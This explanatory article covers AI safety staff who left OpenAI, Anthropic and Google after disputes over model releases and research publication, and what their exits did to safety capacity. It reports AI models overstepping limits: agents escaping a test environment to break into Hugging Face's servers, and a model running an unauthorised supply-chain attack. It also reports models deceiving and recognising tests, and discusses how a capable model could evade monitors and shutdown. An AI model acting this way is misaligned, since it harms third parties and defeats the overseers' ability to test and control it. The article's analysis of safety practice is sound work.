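# Departures of AI safety staff after disputes over release and disclosure, and their effect on safety capacity

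## What safety teams do and how people leave them

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Each employs safety staff to find, measure, reduce or report the risks of its models. Since 2020, some of these staff have resigned or lost their jobs after disagreeing with their employer. Some of the disagreements were release disputes, about whether or when to release a model or product, or what testing to do first. Others were disclosure disputes, about what to tell outsiders about findings, risks or incidents, and when. The effect of these departures on a company's ability to keep its models safe is hard to establish, and depends first on what the people who left had been doing.

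### Between training and release

Nobody fully knows what a newly trained model can do, so safety staff begin with evaluations, which are sets of tasks that measure the model's abilities and how it tends to behave. Much of what they look for comes from the company's safety framework, its published rules linking levels of model capability to required safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concentrated on cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

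In a cybersecurity evaluation, for instance, testers give the model hacking exercises to complete, vary the instructions and tools until they think they have seen the best it can do, and compare the result with a threshold. Deciding when to stop takes judgement, because a low score may mean either that the model is harmless or that the testers gave up too early.

When a model crosses a threshold, staff build safeguards. They train the model further to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor its use after launch. Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety systems at OpenAI from 2024 until July 2026, worked on both the tests and the safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) lists among his duties model alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend), evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and rule-based rewards. In rule-based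 rewards, people write rules for a good answer, a grading model checks answers against them, and training reinforces the answers that comply.

The company publishes the results with the model in a safety report, also called a system card. David Robinson led work on these reports at OpenAI for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Whoever writes the report has to combine many tests of uneven quality into one public account and decide how plainly to state a bad result, so a dispute over disclosure can begin during drafting.

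Safety staff usually advise on a launch, and executives decide. The advice can matter a great deal. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in the week of Robinson's resignation, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Release disputes arise when test results are less clear, or when safety staff and executives interpret them differently.

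Safety staff also investigate incidents, some of which happen long before any launch. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit, to investigate as an outside evaluator, meaning an independent organisation that a company lets examine its models or incidents. Outside evaluators depend on employees who will explain the systems and find the records. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, said that talking to METR was his job (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Mikita Balesni, dismissed with him, worked with other companies on monitorability, which is how far people can tell what a model is doing and why, for example by reading its written reasoning.

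### The five parts of safety capacity

Safety capacity is a company's ability to find risks and act on them. It depends on people, knowledge, authority, resources and open channels for reporting bad news. A departure can damage one of these without affecting the others, so it helps to know what evidence is relevant to each. Most of the useful evidence is held inside the company.

| Part | What insiders could count | What outsiders can see |
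|---|---|---|
| People | Headcount by specialism; turnover (the share of staff who leave in a given period); months a post stays empty | Announced exits; interim heads; job advertisements |
| Knowledge | Tests a successor can rerun without help; tasks only one person can do | Tests that vanish from later safety reports |
| Authority | Launches that safety staff delayed or changed; how often executives overruled them | Reporting lines; postponed launches |
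| Resources | Computing power delivered against computing power promised; days allowed for testing | Public pledges; testing periods given in safety reports |
| Channels for bad news | Concerns raised, time to an answer, and the later careers of those who raised them | Unfavourable results in print; access for outside evaluators; employees who criticise the company and keep their jobs |

Headcount is the easiest part of safety capacity to measure, but it can mislead. When Heidecke left in July 2026, OpenAI named Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems. By mid-August, a spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety" in a statement to The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). OpenAI had filled the post within weeks, but it is unclear how much of Heidecke's working knowledge had passed to anyone else.

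Institutional knowledge is what an organisation can do because of what its members know, including things nobody wrote down. At a young company, a few people may hold much of it. Besides overseeing the 12 safety reports, Robinson led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework now in force, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his remark that, after three and a half years, he was among the company's longest-tenured employees. The remark is weak evidence of high turnover, because fast hiring would produce short average tenure even if nobody left. It is better evidence that few colleagues could remember why an older rule or test took the form it did.

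The argument over where safety teams sit in a company is about how much authority they have. In July 2026, OpenAI restructured and put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that this would involve safety teams earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. Critics responded that a team reporting inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product, The Next Web reported. Both claims can be true. A safety researcher who works alongside a model's developers may prevent problems that a separate reviewer would catch only at the end, but may also find it harder to tell those developers to stop. OpenAI does not publish how many launches safety staff delayed or altered before and after the change, which would help settle the question.

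The resources safety teams need are mostly computing power, because safety research on large models requires running them. When OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023 to work on controlling future systems smarter than people, it pledged a fifth of its computing power to the effort. Lawfare quoted Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, as saying when he left in May 2024 that the team had been "struggling for compute". Outsiders cannot see whether a company is keeping a public pledge of this kind, so they learned of the shortfall from Leike after he resigned.

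Bad news reaches people who can act on it only if staff believe it is safe to report. At Anthropic in September 2026, two team leaders, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed a departing colleague's warnings, and Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). This suggests that senior staff, at least, can speak openly about risk in general, though speaking about a specific unreleased test result would be harder. Under a chilling effect, by contrast, staff keep quiet because they have seen others punished or believe they have, whatever the company intended. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used the phrase in Fortune (2024) about colleagues who tried to publish on the risks of advanced AI.

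### Ways of leaving

A public resignation in protest gives outsiders information they would otherwise lack. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about core priorities until matters reached a breaking point (Fortune, 2024), and Robinson published an essay in *The Atlantic*. People who resign can usually choose the date and hand over their work, so the loss of knowledge need not be sudden. But the company loses an internal critic, and the public may discount what that critic says. After Robinson's essay, some readers demanded that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how much stock they hold and have sold.

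A quiet resignation can cost a company as much knowledge as a public one without alerting anyone to a problem. Joshua Achiam, who left OpenAI in July 2026 after almost nine years, gave no specific reason and said he had thought about the decision for a long time, according to 吕 (2026), *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A departure like this may or may not involve a dispute, so anyone counting departures should not assume a motive.

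In a dismissal, unlike a resignation, the employer chooses the timing. Access normally ends at once, which leaves little time for a handover, and the two sides tend to disagree about the cause. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). In the 2026 case of Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information; they said they had put safety before the company's interests. Colleagues who believe the company may decide to follow the rules more carefully, while those who believe the researchers may conclude that speaking frankly with an outside evaluator can get them fired. Even a justified dismissal can therefore stop staff from passing on bad news.

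When a company dissolves a team, its members may all stay, but they lose their shared routine, their budget, and a leader with standing to object on their behalf. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and made its leader, Achiam, "chief futurist". The company said the staff continued similar work, but 吕 reported that Achiam no longer had the power to review new products before launch. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team but did not dispute that senior staff in other teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In two earlier changes of leader, the Preparedness team's outgoing head had moved to another job at the company.

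Safety staff who are hired away take their knowledge to another employer. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, went to Anthropic in 2024. Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, later joined the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. OpenAI can no longer apply their experience to its models, but the industry as a whole may lose nothing, and could gain if the new employer listens to them more.

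One departure can fit several of these descriptions. Within weeks, Leike resigned in protest, OpenAI dissolved his team, and a rival hired him, so it is nearly impossible to tell which event caused a later change at OpenAI.

### Which departures count

A departure counts here if the person's job at a frontier lab was to find, measure, reduce or report model risks. The strongest cases are those in which at least one side, or a credible report, ties the exit to a dispute over release or disclosure. Job content matters more than job title, so Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led a Google team with "ethical AI" in its name, count because the team studied the harms of AI systems. Exits of safety staff without a known dispute also belong in the record, because without them nobody can judge how much of the turnover disputes explain.

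Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, but he does not count as a departing safety employee because he was never on a safety team. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). His case is a useful comparison because his departure drew enormous publicity without directly reducing safety staff.

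Two other comparison cases involve OpenAI researchers outside the safety teams. Zoë Hitzig resigned in February 2026 over the company's direction, the same week that Mrinank Sharma left his post as leader of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team (Future Humanism, 2026). At least two researchers had left by late 2025 because they thought OpenAI was too guarded about the research it published, according to Windows Central. In a further case, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026 who had opposed a planned release of erotica on ChatGPT, the *Wall Street Journal* reported the following month. The company said the reason was sex discrimination against a colleague, which the executive denied, according to the radio station KFGO.

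The list below leans towards OpenAI staff and people who spoke up. Fortune (2024) named five safety researchers who had left OpenAI by mid-May of that year. By August, about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left, most without news coverage. OpenAI may lose more safety staff than its rivals, or reporters may cover its departures more.

| Date | Who, and where | Way of leaving | Source |
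|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Ethical AI, Google | Dismissal by Gebru's account, resignation by Google's | Statements by Gebru and Google |
| February 2021 | Margaret Mitchell, co-lead of Ethical AI, Google | Dismissal | Statements by Mitchell and Google |
| 2021 | Founders of Anthropic, OpenAI | Resignation to start a rival | ABC7 Los Angeles |
| Early 2024 | William Saunders, OpenAI | Resignation | Fortune |
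| April 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, OpenAI | Dismissal over alleged leaks | The Decoder |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Resignation, with public criticism later | Fortune |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, co-leads of Superalignment, OpenAI | Resignation, Leike's in protest; end of the team | The Next Web |
| August 2024 | John Schulman, OpenAI | Move to Anthropic | Fortune |
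| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, head of AGI Readiness, OpenAI | Resignation; end of the team | The Next Web |
| Late 2024 | Lilian Weng, head of safety systems, OpenAI | Resignation; later move to a start-up | The Next Web |
| Late 2025 | At least two researchers, OpenAI | Resignation over publication (comparison) | Windows Central |
| January 2026 (reported in February) | A safety executive, OpenAI | Dismissal, reason in dispute | KFGO |
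| February 2026 | Mission Alignment team, OpenAI | Dissolution | 吕 |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, head of Safeguards Research, Anthropic | Public resignation | Future Humanism |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Public resignation (comparison) | Future Humanism |
| July 2026 | Joshua Achiam, chief futurist, OpenAI | Resignation, no specific reason given | 吕 |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, OpenAI | Exit after a reorganisation | The Next Web |
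| August 2026 | Preparedness team, OpenAI | Reported dissolution, which OpenAI denies | The Next Web |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Public resignation (comparison) | Nolan |
| October 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI | Dismissal, reason in dispute | Chan |
| October 2026 | David Robinson, head of safety transparency work, OpenAI | Public resignation | Constantin |

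## Disputes over releasing models

### From launch date to decision

Executives often set a launch date before anyone knows whether the model is safe to launch. They consider rivals, customers and investors as well as the state of the model. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as struggling to balance safety research against building models that would win over developers, as both companies prepared to go public.

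If training overruns and the release date doesn't move, testers have less time. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. By 2025 some staff and outside testers had a few days. OpenAI answered that it had automated many of its tests, which lets a team run more of them in a day. Automation helps less when testers do not yet know what to look for, or when a model recognises a test and may behave differently. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, often recognised tests. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an excitable article on a Chinese financial news site, the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that good behaviour over such a short testing period could not show whether the model was aligned.

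Safety staff then use the results to advise on the release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. A board committee oversees them and can delay a launch. According to 华尔街见闻, the committee also has final approval over safety decisions. Anthropic's 2024 rules gave the decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". The executives who chose the release date therefore also decide whether to keep it, unless the board intervenes.

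After an objection to a release, staff may run another test and find that the worry was unfounded, or engineers may add a safeguard or limit who can use the model. Executives may accept the risk and launch anyway. Occasionally they cancel, as OpenAI did in late September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, attributed the decision to the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

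Safety staff were in a strong position in that case because the model had failed the company's own tests. Executives can more easily overrule an objection without a failed test to support it. For example, an employee who thinks a week of testing is too short cannot point to the danger that a longer test would have found. Those who oppose training the next model at all are in an even weaker position, because a launch review happens after training.

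A staff member who loses one argument over a release can stay and try again at the next launch with better evidence. Staying starts to look pointless when they expect to lose for the same reason every time and cannot get anyone to discuss that reason. David Robinson described this position in his resignation essay, which Bot Mutiny quoted. He wrote that perhaps he should have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes.

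### The founders of Anthropic

The earliest large departure of this kind was from OpenAI in 2020 and 2021. Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, left with his sister Daniela Amodei, its vice-president of safety and policy, and several colleagues, and they founded a rival company, Anthropic.

Accounts of the split differ. In a friendly announcement in December 2020, OpenAI said that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research, and that it supported the move. Journalists have often described a quarrel over commercialisation that intensified after Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019. Amodei rejected that version in a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that he had helped to build GPT-3 and turn it into a product, and that the disagreement was about how to do such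 things, particularly how carefully and honestly. He added that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that people with a vision of their own should leave and pursue it.

OpenAI had good reason to make the loss of a research chief sound amicable, and Amodei, as the head of a competitor, benefits from a founding story about principle. He was also speaking four years later, after Anthropic had become a large commercial business. But his denial fits what the founders did next. Anthropic also trained large models and sold access to them, which people who objected to commercial AI as such would probably not have done.

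None of these accounts describes Anthropic's founders leaving over a particular launch that OpenAI's leaders forced through. GPT-3 is the obvious candidate, because OpenAI began offering it to outside developers in June 2020, but Amodei named it as something he had worked on. The founders seem to have lost confidence in the people who would make later decisions. They could act on that because, unlike most safety staff, they had enough senior researchers leaving together and enough money from investors to make launch decisions themselves.

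### Leike, computing power and GPT-4o

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. The next day, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, announced they were leaving. Leike gave his reasons that week, and they may seem connected to the launch.

His public complaint went beyond the shortage of computing power. Lawfare quoted him as writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including their security and monitoring. He did not say that GPT-4o was unsafe or that he had tried to stop its release.

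In July 2023 OpenAI pledged the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured up to that date, spread over four years. This was less than the usual summary, "a fifth of OpenAI's computing power", suggests. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it had to provide 20 units in total, or five a year if spread evenly. If its supply grew quickly, it could keep the pledge with a shrinking share of its total. The pledge also set no yearly minimum, so OpenAI could provide far less than an even share for ten months without strictly breaking it.

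By several accounts, OpenAI did fall behind on the computing power it had promised the team. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune in May 2024 that it had never received anything close to 20 per cent, and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this. Every group at a frontier lab wants more computing power than it can have, so a refusal shows what priority a team had without showing what executives believed about the danger. Lawfare's writer therefore went further than the evidence in thinking the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The reason may not have mattered much to Leike, who could not do the research either way. When he left, OpenAI dissolved the team that was supposed to receive the rest of the computing power.

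OpenAI's leaders did not dispute Leike's account in detail. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with him that the company had a lot more to do. In a longer statement, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was acceptable for safety requirements to delay releases.

Two months later, in July 2024, the *Washington Post* cast doubt on that assurance. It reported that leaders had fixed the May launch date for GPT-4o in advance and that staff had felt pressure to hurry through the tests. OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release, and the tests for catastrophic risks took place in a single week. An unnamed member of the Preparedness team, which ran those tests, admitted that the schedule had been tight and said the company was rethinking its approach. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had not cut corners, though the launch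 had been stressful for staff. Both sides agree that the time was short but disagree about whether the tests suffered. The absence of a later catastrophe would not settle this, because even a rushed test can correctly find a harmless model safe.

The launch of GPT-4o probably had little direct effect on Leike's resignation. Another team was responsible for the tests, and Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time. But the launch is a fair example of what he was complaining about. He seems to have lost trust through a long series of decisions about resources.

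### Coxon and the race to self-improvement

Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 in a thread of seven posts. He feared recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities without human help, then uses the improved capabilities to go further. His objection concerned a stage well before a model's launch. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, noted that no company had announced a working system of this kind, although both of Coxon's employers were already automating parts of their research. In April, Anthropic had revealed that its model Claude had completed a research experiment with minimal human input.

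Coxon argued that such systems would soon be superhuman, able to hack anything and to acquire real power and resources. He wrote that the people building them privately fear AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives soften this in public to sound sensible. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that many people at OpenAI carried on because they had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had absorbed it but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build superhuman AI first.

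Coxon's account of Anthropic is close to the reasoning behind the company's founding five years earlier. A careful group that leaves a company it does not trust and builds a competitor gains control over its own launches, but it also adds another company to the race. Coxon called entering the last stage of that race a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (an office messaging service). He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure around it but, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call it fake.

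Anthropic's senior staff accepted most of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, but said Anthropic was trying its best. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, reports that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and then published a plan to keep building.

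The two sides largely agreed about the danger but disagreed about what a single company should do. Anthropic's defenders usually argue that if it stopped, the lead would pass to whoever worries least about the danger. This argument is serious if the others will carry on regardless, but weaker if a company that keeps racing makes an agreement to slow down less likely. Coxon was more hopeful about such an agreement than his former colleagues' behaviour implied. He thought the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had made an agreement on pace among American companies more feasible. He was less confident about the rest of the world, and suggested that preventing a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. Neither side can prove its case in advance, because nobody knows what competitors would do until someone offers to stop.

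In his thread, Coxon asked other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. This was the closest he came to discussing a particular decision, and he did not mention any release. Fortune reported that, on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Coxon's question was about starting training, so a launch review would have come far too late to address it. He had already tried changing employers, and this time he left the industry.

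### Robinson and the end of trial and error

Robinson knew the launch process from the inside, and his essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026 was mainly about its speed. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that he described his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who tried to make good choices. He blamed the way the company worked, arguing that it was rushing from one launch to the next without taking the care he thought necessary.

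OpenAI releases a system, watches for problems, and strengthens the safeguards when it finds them, a method it calls "iterative deployment". Robinson called this trial and error. He objected that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that those failures grow as the systems become more capable. Either problem would be tolerable alone, because most technologies fail occasionally and a powerful one is acceptable if it rarely fails. Together, they mean that a company that keeps using this method will eventually cause a failure too large to learn from.

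Robinson cited incidents as evidence. OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face breach, but they failed again. The second time, according to 华尔街见闻, the monitoring system raised an alarm but didn't shut the model down, and two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the training run by hand. The News International reported that Robinson asked readers to imagine agents acting like ransomware gangs that never sleep and lock up hospitals' computers.

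He also doubted the measurements in the kind of safety report he used to oversee. He wrote that the industry's ways of checking whether a model shares human values are "coarse", so a company cannot be sure that a model with good scores will behave well in use. A September test by Britain's AI Security Institute illustrates the difficulty. GPT-6 Astra mounted an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, and its reasoning often mentioned that the environment was simulated. 华尔街见闻, which described the test, asked whether the model had acted freely because it recognised the simulation or would do the same in the real world, but nobody could say.

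Robinson proposed that AI companies borrow methods from industries that already manage catastrophic risk, such as aviation and nuclear power, because he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He also proposed that, before building markedly stronger systems, companies develop a science that can ensure models choose safely when nobody is watching. He did not expect them to do this unprompted. He thought specific rules and new laws would not be enough without a change of culture, and that much of the incentive for that change would have to come from outside the companies.

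OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company does "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He said it was also tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside evaluators, and improving monitoring to catch worrying behaviour earlier in training. Recent events supported his claim about pausing, as OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra days before the essay appeared and had also stopped training its most advanced models, according to The News International.

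Robinson's resignation is hard to read as a protest against a release, because he left in the same week that the launch process stopped one. He was still advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency on 10 September, so he may have decided late, although people do recruit for teams they intend to leave. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers about two days before he published, but TechCrunch reported no link between the two events, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. The cancelled launch is compatible with his complaint that the company fixes problems one at a time and never slows down enough to change how it works.

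Some of Robinson's critics suspected an organised campaign. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but wrote that the decision to speak out was his alone. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, defended him as sober and free of ideology, and agreed with his central point that safety practices from a year earlier, which had worked then, no longer prevented serious accidents.

### The case for iterative deployment

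OpenAI's argument for releasing models is stronger than the phrase "trial and error" suggests. It rests on a view of how AI progresses, which thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. If artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) arrives in one sudden jump, the company argues, experience with today's systems teaches little, and the best a company can do is rehearse by treating weak models with more caution than they need. If progress is continuous, people can learn from each system how to handle the next. Releasing a system shows how people misuse it, gives society time to adjust, and lets people enjoy the benefits sooner.

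There are good arguments for releasing models gradually. Millions of users will try things that testers did not think of. A company that withheld its models for two years would avoid small public failures, but it would then release a very large change all at once. In the meantime, it would probably use the models internally, where outsiders could not see their capabilities.

Iterative deployment does not have to be fast, either. OpenAI cited GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, as an example of the excessive caution it had outgrown. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, who helped plan that release, disagreed. In a post that Fortune (2025) reported, he wrote that the launch was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had published GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one. If Brundage is right, a company can deploy iteratively and still wait for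 the lessons of one step before taking the next. Much of Robinson's complaint about sprinting would then be about pace, and OpenAI could address it without giving up iterative deployment.

His deeper objection would remain, which is that learning from failure works only while the failures are small enough to survive, visible enough to notice, and slow enough to fix before the next model arrives. Brundage himself came to doubt that these conditions still held. After Robinson's essay, he said iterative deployment may have made sense in the days of GPT-3, but that people had since linked many deaths to AI and the industry was rushing towards risks on the scale of extinction. The well-known pseudonymous commentator roon told him he had nothing to regret because iterative deployment had been a huge success. They may both be right, since the approach could have worked in earlier years and become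 too dangerous later.

The Hugging Face breach poses a problem for both sides. It happened during testing, so a policy of releasing less would not have prevented it, and defenders of release can fairly say that it does not count against releasing models to the public. But their argument assumes that a model causes harm, and developers learn from it, after release. A model that can break into another company's servers during a test may do harm before anyone has met to discuss a launch. Jain seemed to accept this when she said that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as for users. At the end of September OpenAI published safety rules for training, under which executives hold a veto, according to a headline in 华尔街见闻.

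Nuclear plant safety practices might help AI developers, but their main idea is redundancy, which depends on barriers failing independently. If three independent barriers each fail once in a hundred times, all three fail together once in a million. Robinson wanted layers like these so that an inevitable human mistake "does not open a door to disaster". Automatic shutdown is an obvious place to start, since two and a half hours passed between alarm and shutdown at OpenAI, whereas a reactor's protection system shuts it down automatically when readings pass a limit. But unlike water and uranium, a capable model can look for gaps in the safety system, and if it has learned to get round one restriction, it may get round the others by the same means. Three barriers would then protect little better than one.

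Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor and OpenAI researcher, raised another difficulty. He said AI had advanced in a few years about as far as aviation did between the Wright brothers' first flight and an industry that carries billions of people. Aviation learned its safety lessons through serious accidents, but it developed slowly enough to absorb them. AI does not have that much time. This comparison can support either side. The industries that Robinson admires also acquired much of their discipline through accidents, but a newer industry can adopt the resulting practices without repeating those accidents. Robinson made this point when he wrote that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do", in a passage that Constantin quoted.

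No other industry can supply an understanding of how large models behave. Engineers can calculate how a reactor will respond when a pump fails, but nobody can yet calculate how a large model will respond in a situation its testers never tried. Robinson's demand for a new science addresses this problem. It would constrain a company much more than extra barriers would, because the company would have to stop building stronger systems until the science existed. OpenAI's stated position sounds similar. Pusateri said the company was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", but this leaves OpenAI to judge when a model has reached that limit.

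## Disputes over publishing research findings

### How publication review works

Safety staff also argue with their employers about publishing research papers. Frontier labs usually require researchers to submit papers for internal review before sending them to a conference or journal, and the reviewers may approve a paper, ask for changes or reject it.

Companies have good reasons to withhold some information. A paper may contain a training method that rivals could copy, details of how the company protects its models from theft, or instructions that would help someone misuse a model. These reasons often apply to only part of a paper, or only for a while. If a researcher finds a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards, the company can publish how often the safeguards fail and withhold the prompt until engineers fix the flaw.

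The same reviewers can see when a finding will embarrass the company. They can ask for milder wording, or delay the paper until it misses a conference deadline. Delay alone can do a lot of damage, because within six months a company may have replaced the model that the paper describes. A researcher asked to make changes often can't tell whether the reviewer is worried about security or the company's reputation.

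*Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report published by Insurance Journal, described a new round of review at Google on top of the usual check for trade secrets. Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they took up certain subjects, including the oil industry, China, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

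In at least three cases, Google asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper was about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. A senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. Their draft had raised concerns about disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. In the published version, they wrote that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and they removed all references to Google products.

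Another group found that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 email exchanges with reviewers, the researchers published the finding but cut a passage on how such leaks might infringe copyright or break European privacy law. Company lawyers have an ordinary reason to want such a passage cut, since an opponent could quote it in court, but regulators would have had an equally good reason to want to read it.

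Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Reviewers clearly did not stop most such work, but the count does not show how many of the papers they had softened before publication.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which had about 12 members. In 2020 they and several colleagues, including University of Washington linguist Emily Bender, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models. The title refers to systems that produce plausible text from statistical patterns without understanding it.

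MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised the draft. Gebru and her coauthors argued that training large language models uses a lot of energy and money, and that poorer communities bear much of the environmental harm. They warned that the training data were too large for anyone to check for racist and other abusive language. They also thought the models drew effort away from research into systems that might understand language, and that their fluent text could easily fool people. Google was already using one of these models, BERT, in its search engine.

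Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October 2020 and received approval the next day, according to Vice. On 19 November, at a meeting called with a few hours' notice, the vice-president Megan Kacholia told her to withdraw it by 27 November. In an email to colleagues, printed in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, Gebru wrote that her manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but that she was not allowed to know who had written them. She had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers for comment, and had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before she began writing.

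Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Kacholia answered the following Monday by asking her to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or taken the authors' names off it. Gebru then set conditions for staying at Google. According to Dean, she asked who had taken part in the review and exactly what they had said, and wrote that if Google refused, she would leave and work out an end date. Google cut off her account on 2 December, while she was on holiday, and she learned from her staff that she had lost her job.

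Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google says that it accepted her resignation and brought it forward. Their accounts of the events are closer than this suggests, since both say that she offered to leave at a later date. She had expected to negotiate that date after her holiday, but Google ended her employment at once. Because Google decided when she left, "dismissal" seems the better word for the final step.

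Accounts differ on why Google wanted the paper withdrawn. Dean told staff that it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased, and that reviewers had received it one day before the deadline when they needed two weeks. But the draft had 128 references, and MIT Technology Review found that it discussed some of the work on smaller models and on measuring bias. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Vice reported that a group of Google employees campaigning for Gebru had published figures indicating that 41 per cent of approvals came after the deadline. If the figures are right, Google seldom enforced the two-week rule.

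Dean may have been right that the draft had gaps, but authors normally fix missing references by adding them, and the conference's reviewers had not yet judged the paper. A concern for scholarship would explain a demand for revisions much better than an order to withdraw the paper.

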